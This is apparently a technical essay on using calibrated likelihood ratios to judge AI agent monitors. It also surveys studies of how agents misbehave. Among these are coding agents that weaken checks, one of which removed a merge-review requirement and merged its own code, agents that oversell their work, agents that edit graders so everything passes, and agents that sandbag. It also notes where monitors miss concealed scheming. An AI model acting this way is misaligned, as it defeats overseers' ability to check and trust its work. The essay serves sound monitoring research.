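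Calibrated likelihood ratios can give an estimate without any threshold. An observation x occurs in the traffic with probability

(1 − π) P(x | B) + π P(x | M) = P(x | B) × (1 − π + πr),

where r is its ratio. The factor P(x | B) doesn't depend on π. For N independent actions with ratios r₁ … r_N, the most likely base rate is therefore the π that maximises

Σ log(1 − π + πrᵢ).

The EM algorithm described earlier converges to the same maximum. If the monitor returns only flags, the result is the Rogan–Gladen estimate, with any negative value set to zero.

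Using scores instead of flags makes the estimate more precise. In the example with two normal distributions, suppose the base rate is 1 in 10,000 and the developer has a million actions. Flags at a false positive rate of 0.1% give a standard error equal to 70% of the base rate. The full scores reduce the standard error to 34%, provided every likelihood ratio is exactly right.

The slope of the sum shows what happens if the ratios are wrong. Differentiating with respect to π gives

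Σ (rᵢ − 1) / (1 − π + πrᵢ),

which at π = 0 is the sum of rᵢ − 1. The slope only falls as π increases, so the estimate is positive exactly when the average ratio exceeds 1. True ratios average 1 over benign conduct. If the stated ratios average more than that, the method reports misbehaviour in traffic that has none.

Suppose every ratio in the example is too high by the same percentage. With a large amount of traffic, the estimates settle at these values:

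| Overstatement of every ratio | Estimate with no misbehaviour | Estimate with 1 case per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.0 per 10,000 |
| 5% | 0.3 per 10,000 | 1.6 per 10,000 |
| 20% | 3.2 per 10,000 | — |

A 20% error would barely affect a decision about one action, but in the last column it creates a false base rate three times the real one. Collecting more traffic makes the wrong estimate look more precise.

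To remove this error, a developer has to rescale the ratios until they average 1 over actions verified as benign, which the Rogan–Gladen correction also needs. Rescaling them to average 1 over the traffic used for the estimate would force the estimate to zero. The estimate covers only misbehaviour that scores like the calibration positives.

### Transluce's measurement of coding agents

The research organisation Transluce used a language model to judge 8,600 real sessions with coding agents (Zhang 2026, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*). Some sessions came from a public collection called SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own work. The model checked for monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens a check on its work without permission, and overselling, in which an agent describes its work as more complete or better verified than it is.

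| Traffic | Severe monitor evasion | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|
| Public sessions | 1.9% of 4,990 | 1.8% of 4,788 |
| Transluce's sessions | 0.0% of 3,671 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences. In one severe case, a project's main branch required an approving review before any merge. The agent removed that requirement, merged its own code and then restored the requirement.

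Transluce built the judge by running draft instructions on 100 random sessions, checking the cases marked severe and comparing results with a small hand-labelled set. A second model then argued against each severe verdict, and the team reviewed the disagreements. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* gives the judge's full instructions but no true or false positive rate. A sample of 100 sessions would contain about two severe cases of each kind, which is enough to improve the instructions but not to measure the judge's errors. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction to the 1.9% figure shows how much depends on them:

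| True positive rate | False positive rate | Corrected rate of severe evasion |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| 90% | 1% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 1% | 1.8% |

The judge found severe evasion in at most one of Transluce's own 3,671 sessions, so its false positive rate there is probably below about 0.13%. If the same held for the public sessions, false positives would explain little of the 1.9%. But the judge can report evasion only in sessions that contain a check to evade, and Transluce notes that many sessions contain none. The public sessions may therefore have offered more opportunities for false positives.

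Missed cases are a bigger concern, because the judge was instructed to treat unknown facts as grounds against a severe verdict, and Transluce found omissions harder to detect than active misconduct. The real rate in these sessions could therefore be well above 2%.

One user accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases, possibly because that user's projects had explicit review rules. If sessions were independent, sampling error would put the rate between about 1.5% and 2.3%. Because so many cases came from one person, a different group of users could easily have a rate outside that range, as Transluce's own traffic did.

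So the study is good evidence that severe evasion happens in ordinary use, and the rate in these public sessions was probably nearer 1 in 50 than 1 in 10,000. It doesn't give a base rate for another company's agents or for deliberate sabotage. Transluce could narrow the uncertainty by reading a few hundred sessions. Reading all of the roughly 95 marked for severe evasion would show how many were real, and reading 300 random unmarked ones without finding a severe case would put the missed cases at no more than about 1% of sessions.

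### Zero alerts at OpenAI

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking had reviewed tens of millions of agent trajectories over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, and many of these were deliberate tests by staff. No real conversation triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for serious misalignment such as coherent scheming.

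If n trajectories contain misbehaviour at rate π, the monitor should raise about n × π × TPR correct alerts. Having seen none, the developer can apply the rule of three to the product π × TPR, which gives a 95% upper limit of

π ≤ 3 / (n × TPR).

Taking "tens of millions" as 20 million, the limits are:

| True positive rate for the most serious misbehaviour | Upper limit on the base rate | Cases that could have occurred |
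|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 6 million | 3 |
| 10% | 1 in 670,000 | 30 |
| 1% | 1 in 67,000 | 300 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 670 | 30,000 |
| 0 | no limit | no limit |

The limit on the number of cases is 3 / TPR, however much traffic the monitor reads. Reviewing ten times as many trajectories without an alert would lower the limit on the rate but not the limit on the number of cases.

OpenAI's monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, which is some evidence about its true positive rate. If there were ten such reports, the lower 95% limit on the true positive rate for cases like them would be 74%. However, employees report only what they notice, and a competent scheming agent would try to avoid being noticed. The monitor also scored perfectly in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code, but OpenAI said that this test was easier than real deployment in several respects.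 It acknowledged that it can't yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in open-ended real traffic.

The absence of alerts therefore puts an upper bound on how often OpenAI's agents misbehaved in ways the monitor can recognise, but nobody knows which row of the table applies to concealed scheming.

However, the lack of alerts in 20 million trajectories does limit the false positive rate at the highest severity to at most about 1.5 in 10 million on that traffic. Even if the monitor catches only 10% of the most serious misbehaviour, a future alert on similar traffic would have a likelihood ratio of at least about 670,000. Such an alert would deserve immediate attention, even though the earlier lack of alerts proved little.

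### A judge whose warnings never reached the gate

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a monitor whose report of no failures was misleading. The monitor checked a conversational agent that takes food and drink orders for restaurant brands. A language model judged each conversation, and an automated gate decided whether the conversation had failed. In one batch of 100 test conversations, the gate reported no failures, but a human reviewer confirmed 23 distinct defects. The defects described in the paper include adding phantom items to a customer's cart and mishandling an order confirmation.

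The Rogan–Gladen correction can't fix this. When the flag rate is zero, its numerator is the negative of the false positive rate, so the estimate is zero or negative no matter what true positive rate the developer assumes. If the gate never flags these defects, its true and false positive rates are both zero, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

The judging model had detected many of the problems. It wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of these notes described faults in order confirmation or cart state. But the judge could score only customer intent, brand tone of voice and personalisation, and it filed 113 of the 114 under tone of voice. The gate didn't use those scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.

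A few planted defects would have exposed the fault immediately, because the gate would have missed every one. The developer might also have been able to calibrate the notes as scores, but Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how often the judge wrote such notes about good conversations.

Human reviewers also miss defects. When two people independently read 80 conversations, one marked 15 as defective and the other marked 9, and they agreed on only 8. Most of the disagreements were real defects that one reader had missed. A base rate estimated from human review can therefore be too low even when the reviewers read every conversation.

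### Estimating the probability of behaviour nobody has seen

All these methods count misbehaviour that has already happened. Some behaviour is so harmful that it must never happen, and researchers at the Alignment Research Center want to estimate its probability from the model itself. They want to estimate how likely an input drawn from a specified distribution is to make the model do something that a detector would classify as catastrophic.

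The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explains why searching for bad inputs may not be enough. A deceptive model might behave well whenever it detects signs of a test. It would still misjudge the situation occasionally, perhaps once in a trillion inputs, so its probability of catastrophe would be higher than a safe model's. No search would find that input, but a good estimate of the probability could distinguish the two models.

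The proposed approach is to describe how a model's activations are distributed and calculate how often they would combine dangerously. Suppose a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active together, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If they are independent, the probability is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by sampling. This estimate depends heavily on the assumption of independence, as does the result when developers multiply the likelihood ratios of several monitors.

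*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested the idea on language models with one, two and four layers. The stand-in for misbehaviour was one particular token, which the model produced with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Wu and Hilton obtained the true probabilities from about four billion random inputs and allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model.

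One of Wu and Hilton's methods splits each activation into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent. This turns n real activations into n² artificial ones, which can include combinations that never occurred. The method was more accurate than random sampling but less accurate than importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the target token and then corrects for oversampling them. Wu and Hilton still see a reason to pursue methods that need no search. If a model's output were a cryptographic hash of its input, finding an input that produces a given output would be infeasible, but estimating that output's probability would be easy.

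Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling over inputs often returns zero for the rarest tokens, because it finds no input that produces them, while the recombination method tends to overestimate. Their method raises a threshold in steps. At each step it keeps the activations closest to producing the token and makes new ones near them. It then multiplies together the fractions that passed each step. This was more accurate than recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models and about equal on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates heavily, recombination could score better. The experiments still used tiny models and single tokens.

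Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, got further by fixing the question and estimating how often a model answers it harmfully. They make an unsafe version of the model by shifting its activations, then sample responses from that version. Each harmful response x counts with weight

P(x | original model) / P(x | unsafe version),

and the average over all samples, with harmless ones counted as zero, estimates the original model's rate. This weight is a likelihood ratio that needs no classifier or calibration, since both models' probabilities for any text can be computed exactly.

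If a fifth of the unsafe version's responses are harmful, and those harmful responses have an average weight of 1 in 2,000, the estimated rate is 0.2 / 2,000, or 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues could estimate rates of about this size from 500 samples, whereas 500 responses from the original model would contain 0.05 harmful ones on average. Across their tests, the method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

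They also showed that many questions can produce such rare responses. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered 1.6% of 313 harmful questions harmfully when it gave its most likely response. When it gave 10,000 random responses to each question, it answered 74% of the questions harmfully at least once.

The method has two weaknesses when used to monitor agents. If the unsafe version rarely misbehaves in the way the original does, the samples can miss that behaviour and the estimate will usually be too low. Long sessions are also a problem because each session's weight is a product over every token, so a few sessions can end up with nearly all the total weight. Angell and colleagues reduce this problem by using the unsafe version only for the start of a response and letting the original model finish it. They tested this on answers to questions, not on agents working through thousands of steps.

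Rewording some questions changed their estimates by several orders of magnitude. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reports estimates for a different behaviour, extreme consumption of computing resources, in ten open models and two frontier ones. These estimated probabilities also varied substantially with both the model and the collection of prompts. A developer who wants to use such an estimate as the base rate for a deployment therefore has to draw the prompts from that deployment's work.

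## Which decisions a monitor score can support

What to do about possible misbehaviour depends on both its probability and the harm each possible mistake would do. If blocking an action wastes ten seconds and letting it through might destroy a company's records, a very small probability can justify the block. The likelihood ratio needed to justify a block therefore depends on how the harms of the two mistakes compare.

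### A threshold based on costs

Suppose that acting on a benign case costs C_F, that failing to act on real misbehaviour costs C_M, and that p is the probability of misbehaviour given the score. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_F, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_M. Acting is therefore cheaper when

p / (1 − p) > C_F / C_M.

The left side is the posterior odds, so dividing both sides by the prior odds gives a rule for the likelihood ratio r:

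r > (C_F / C_M) × (1 − π) / π.

If a miss and a false alarm cost the same, the developer should act only when misbehaviour is more likely than not. Suppose instead that one action in 100,000 is misbehaviour and a miss costs 10,000 times as much as a false alarm. The developer should then act when the likelihood ratio is above 99,999 / 10,000, or about 10. An action with a ratio just above 10 has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being misbehaviour, but acting on it still saves money on average.

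The next table applies four policies to a million actions from the example with two normal distributions, counting each false alarm as one unit of cost:

| Policy | Misbehaviour caught, out of 10 | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Act when misbehaviour is more likely than not | 0.1 | 0.05 | 99,000 |
| Act when the ratio exceeds 10 | 7.7 | 11,700 | 35,000 |
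| Always act | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |

Waiting until misbehaviour is more likely than not would be almost as expensive as having no monitor.

Low thresholds also need much less data because, by the rule of three, the number of benign examples required is proportional to the likelihood ratio claimed.

The rule depends on the base rate. If misbehaviour really occurred once in a million actions, acting at a ratio of 10 would result in a loss of about 14,000 units, compared with 10,000 for never acting. C_M should include only the harm that acting would prevent. If, half the time, a blocked agent finds another way to do the same damage, C_M halves and the threshold doubles.

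Researchers often fix the false positive rate instead. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (METR, 2026) tested whether monitors notice agents doing a hidden side task, and set the threshold to flag 5% of innocent runs. That is a reasonable way to compare monitors, but as a policy it implies a judgement about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. In the example with two normal distributions, the lowest score flagged at a 5% false positive rate has a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, acting on that score makes sense only if a miss is about 65,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

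### Four uses and what they require

| Use | Required quantity | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing cases for a fixed review budget | Scores in the right order | Labelled cases showing that higher scores contain more misbehaviour |
| Blocking an action that the agent can retry | True and false positive rates | Local benign traffic and realistic positives |
| Declaring an incident | A calibrated ratio and a defensible base rate | Calibration data that reach the score in question, and an independent estimate of the base rate |
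| Claiming that a deployment is free of misbehaviour | A lower limit on the true positive rate | Many positives of every relevant kind, including concealed ones |

A team that can read 200 sessions a week should read the 200 with the highest scores. Any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores selects the same 200, so calibration matters only when some sessions could do far more harm than others. If one session has a likelihood ratio of 100 and another has a ratio of 20 but could do ten times the damage, the team should read the second one first. That comparison needs ratios that are correct relative to each other, but the base rate cancels if it is the same for both sessions.

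*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) applies a similar principle during training. It studies reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task. A lightweight check graded every answer, and a stronger, more resource-intensive one audited only a few. The training method scores each answer relative to the others in its group, so a hack is rewarded most when few of the others pass. Prioritising audits of the groups with the fewest passes suppressed hacking with a small number of audits, in two environments with models of 3 and 4 billion parameters.

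Deciding whether to block an action requires knowing the monitor's error rates, because each mistake harms someone. At the 0.4% false positive rate that Anthropic reported for auto mode, about a third of sessions with 100 tool calls would have at least one wrong block, if the errors were independent. That is tolerable when the agent can try a safer route, but less so when the decision is final. For example, *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index began giving a score of zero to attempts it flagged as reward hacking on one of its benchmarks.

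A ranking like that needs separate false positive rates for honest successes and honest failures. A false flag on an honest success takes away a point the agent earned, while one on an honest failure doesn't affect the score, because the attempt had already failed. If the monitor wrongly flags 5% of honest successes, an agent that honestly solves 60% of tasks gets a score of 57%. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) reports the two rates separately and sets a limit of 20% on the rate for honest failures. That limit matters more if the flag becomes a public accusation of cheating, because a false flag on an honest failure can then harm the agent's developer as much as one on an honest success.

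Declaring an incident means asserting that misbehaviour happened, so the posterior probability has to be high. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), which describes an open model for office work, reports an audit of 4,352 agent runs that confirmed reward hacking in four, or about 1 in 1,100. At that base rate, a 90% probability requires a likelihood ratio of about 9,800. A flag with a ratio of 200 raises the probability to about 16%, and a second review would then need a ratio of about 50 among the flagged runs to reach 90%. The Occamy team gave every suspicious run an independent second review, and confirmed a case only when it could link a specific action to manipulation of the evaluation. All four confirmed runs were repeated attempts at the same task, so even 4,352 runs give an unreliable estimate of the base rate for other tasks.

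A monitor's written account of an incident can be persuasive without being evidence. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a language model to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. When they rewarded it for how concerning its findings were, it learned to manufacture alarming ones. They had to include benign targets in training to keep false positives low. If an auditor is just as likely to produce an alarming report about a benign model as about a bad one, the report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't help distinguish the two.

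The most demanding use of a monitor score is to support a claim that a deployment is free of misbehaviour. Suppose a developer expects ten cases in a million actions and removes every case that the monitor flags. With a true positive rate of 90%, one case remains on average. If cases occur independently, the chance that none remains is e⁻¹, or 37%. For a 95% chance, the true positive rate would have to be about 99.5%. To show that, by the rule of three, the developer would have to test the monitor on about 600 positives with no misses. Those positives would also have to resemble the misbehaviour the developer is worried about, which the developer can't establish from an absence of alerts.

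### A test of AI auditors

*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) tested five current language models, including GPT-5, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 4.8, on one of these jobs, reading the logs of other agents after the fact. The test used labelled agent runs. At a 5% false positive rate, the best models caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). All five models caught an agent that, while working on a programming problem, had edited the grader's scoring function so that every submission would pass.

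OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news report on the study, gives a figure of 98% for GPT-5 on reward hacking and 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, so 40% of flags are correct. A monitor with a true positive rate of 98% and a false positive rate of 5% has a likelihood ratio of 19.6, and would produce that mix at a base rate of about 3.3%. With a lower false positive rate, the same mix would imply a lower base rate.

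That is a high base rate for most deployments. Keeping the same error rates and changing only the base rate gives:

| Base rate | Share of flags that are real | False alarms per 2,000 catches |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3%, implied by the reported figures | 40% | 3,000 |
| 2%, about the rate of severe monitor evasion in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* | 29% | 5,000 |
| 4 in 4,352, as in *Occamy-1.0* | 1.8% | 111,000 |
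| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 1 million |

Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors aren't a feasible way to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. They are useful for that estimate only when misbehaviour is fairly common. If a developer measured the 5% false positive rate on about 1,000 benign runs, sampling error alone would give the corrected base rate a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. The developer could tell that a true rate of 2% was a few per cent or less, but couldn't distinguish a rate of 1 in 1,000 from zero.

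The runs came from METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), which has 103 natural examples of reward hacking and 1,014 runs that people checked and found benign. METR found the hacking through anomalous scores, keyword searches and automated classification, so hacks that leave few traces are probably missing. It found no natural examples of deliberate sandbagging. Instead, it prompted a model to sandbag, then had another model edit the instruction out of the reasoning. METR warns that the label frequencies aren't a meaningful base rate, and that strong results on the dataset are neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real risks.

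*BenchShield* (2026) shows how much error rates can vary with the kind of hacking and the information available to the monitor. It gave a language model the task description, the agent's record and the outcome, but no information about how the grader reached its result. The model missed 65% of the reward hacking and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the honest runs. A flag therefore had a likelihood ratio of 0.56, which makes it weak evidence that the run was honest. The sample was small, but the result is far from 98%. The agent's record shows what the agent tried, but often not whether the attempt affected the grade.

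Investigators already depend on such auditors. Hall and Thompson describe METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face incident, a hack by a swarm of AI agents that left about 1,300 transcripts, some millions of tokens long. METR spent roughly $400,000 on having models analyse the evidence, and reported that one of the models often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing. An auditor with that habit would tend to miss the cases in which the agent had a plausible justification.

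### The expert's ratio and the court's prior

By long-standing convention in court, forensic experts should give only the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule. *Providing a Forensic Expert Opinion on the “Degree of Force”* explains that the prior odds depend on all the other evidence in the case, which is outside the expert's field, and that the posterior odds can't be computed without the prior odds. *Advancing a paradigm shift in evaluation of forensic evidence* lists the Royal Statistical Society and the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes among the bodies that advocate the likelihood-ratio framework.

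For monitors, the team that builds and tests the monitor plays the expert's role. Whoever runs the deployment should choose the base rate and the weight given to each kind of error, because they know more about the users, the agents' permissions and the damage a mistake could do. In many companies the same people do both jobs, but keeping the numbers separate still lets others disagree with one without discarding the rest.

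The ratio must also be about the same proposition as the decision. *Subtleties in Bayesian decision-theoretic analysis for forensic findings* points out that a court decides whether someone committed a crime, while a ratio often concerns only whether a trace came from that person, who may have left it innocently. Similarly, a monitor's ratio for "the agent read a credential it didn't need" can't be used as the ratio for "the agent was trying to steal credentials".

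### Lund and Iyer's objection

*Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (Lund and Iyer, 2017) argues that this division of labour has no basis in Bayesian decision theory. Under that theory, people should multiply their own prior odds by their own likelihood ratio. Using an expert's likelihood ratio instead is a different procedure, and the two ratios can differ for good reasons.

Most propositions cover several scenarios. Lund and Iyer write the likelihood ratio as a weighted average of the probabilities of the evidence over the scenarios for guilt, divided by a weighted average over the scenarios for innocence. The weights are prior probabilities, so an expert who reports the ratio has supplied some priors. A monitor's ratio likewise depends on the assumed mix of misbehaviour.

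Another reason is that many models fit the same finite data. In one of Lund and Iyer's examples, software compared simulated fingerprints and gave each pair a similarity score, much as a monitor scores an action. There were 10,000 pairs from the same finger, with scores up to 227, and 100,000 pairs from different fingers, with scores up to 36. Lund and Iyer counted a pair of distributions as plausible if it passed a statistical test of fit to these scores, then looked for the range of ratios that plausible distributions could give. Kernel densities with the software's default settings, a common choice, failed the test. No pairs from different fingers scored 37 or 38, so an unrestricted distribution can make the ratio's denominator, the probability of such a score for different fingers, arbitrarily small. The ratio at those scores therefore has no upper limit.

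They propose that experts report such ranges under several sets of assumptions, from permissive to strict. They call the sets a lattice of assumptions and the ranges an uncertainty pyramid. They think listing the assumptions behind a single ratio isn't enough, because the list doesn't show how much the ratio would change under different assumptions.

### Morrison's reply

Lund and Iyer work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which announced their paper in a press release. Morrison (2017), in *A response to: “NIST experts urge caution in use of courtroom evidence presentation method”*, called the central argument a straw man. Many forensic statisticians calculate likelihood ratios from relevant data and then test them, though some experts rely on untested personal judgement. Morrison argues that once an expert has calculated and tested a ratio this way, it doesn't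 matter to a court that another model would have given a different number. The court needs to know whether the system the expert used performs well enough under conditions like those of the case.

Morrison wants the expert to explain which population the ratio refers to, how the sample represents that population and the conditions of the case, and how the system performed in tests. A jury that finds the performance only fair can use a more cautious value than the expert's. The two sides disagree less on this than their language suggests. Morrison and Ewald Enzinger argued in 2016 that experts should measure and report the precision of their ratios, and *A response to “Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence”* (2018) also recommends that courts hear how the expert constructed the ratio.

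Aitken, Nordgaard and colleagues (2018), in a commentary on *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, make a different reply, based on an argument by the statistician I. J. Good. Suppose the value of some evidence depends only on its probability x under one hypothesis and its probability y under the other. Adding an irrelevant fact, such as the result of a coin toss, that has probability θ under both hypotheses changes these probabilities to θx and θy, but it shouldn't change the value of the evidence. Only functions of the likelihood ratio, x / y, stay the same for every θ, so the value has to depend on that ratio alone.

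That argument correctly shows that x / y is the right quantity to want, but it doesn't answer Lund and Iyer's main complaint, which is about how well anyone knows x / y.

With monitors, Morrison's reply works for only one half of the likelihood ratio, the false positive rate. A developer can test that rate on plenty of traffic from the deployment itself, so the test conditions match those of the case as closely as possible. The true positive rate for concealed sabotage can't be tested this way, because nobody has a representative sample of such sabotage. For that rate, Lund and Iyer's ranges are the honest alternative.

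A developer can sometimes make a decision even when the likelihood ratio is known only as a range. In the earlier example with blatant and subtle misbehaviour, the ratio for a score of 4 ran from 33 to 1,808, depending on how much of the misbehaviour was subtle. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is 10, so the developer should act whatever the mix. If a miss were only 1,000 times as bad, the threshold would be 100, and the decision would depend on the mix. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, even a ratio of 1,808 is far too low to justify declaring an incident.

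### What a monitor report should state

Slides published by the US Department of Justice list the choices that can change a forensic ratio. Each has a counterpart that the people who test a monitor should report:

| Choice that affects a forensic ratio | What to report for a monitor |
|---|---|
| Relevant population | Which agents, tasks and dates the benign examples cover, and whether the unit is an action or a session |
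| Prior weights on members of the population | The assumed mix of misbehaviour, with a separate ratio for each kind |
| Models and statistical methods | The calibration method, and the ratios that other reasonable methods give |
| Measurement error | Who checked the labels, and how much scores vary when the monitor runs again |
| Sampling variability and bias | The number of positives, negatives and independent sessions, with an interval for the ratio |
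| Reference databases | Whether the positives are real incidents, planted tests or synthetic examples |

If the monitor can answer "unsure", that verdict needs a likelihood ratio too, because it can be more common under one hypothesis than the other. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* makes the same point about examiners who answer "inconclusive".

The report should also include test results on held-out data, and the version of the monitor and its prompt. If it gives a posterior probability, it should also give the base rate used to calculate it.

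A useful addition is the base rate at which acting starts to pay, which follows from rearranging the cost rule. If c is the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss, acting pays when

π > c / (c + r).

For auto mode, a blocked call has a likelihood ratio of about 207. If letting a bad call through is 100 times as bad as wrongly blocking a good one, c is 0.01 and blocking is the better choice when more than about 1 call in 20,700 is misbehaviour. The 95% interval for the ratio gives a threshold between 1 in 14,800 and 1 in 28,900. Someone who runs a deployment may not know the base rate, but can often judge whether it is above or below such a threshold.
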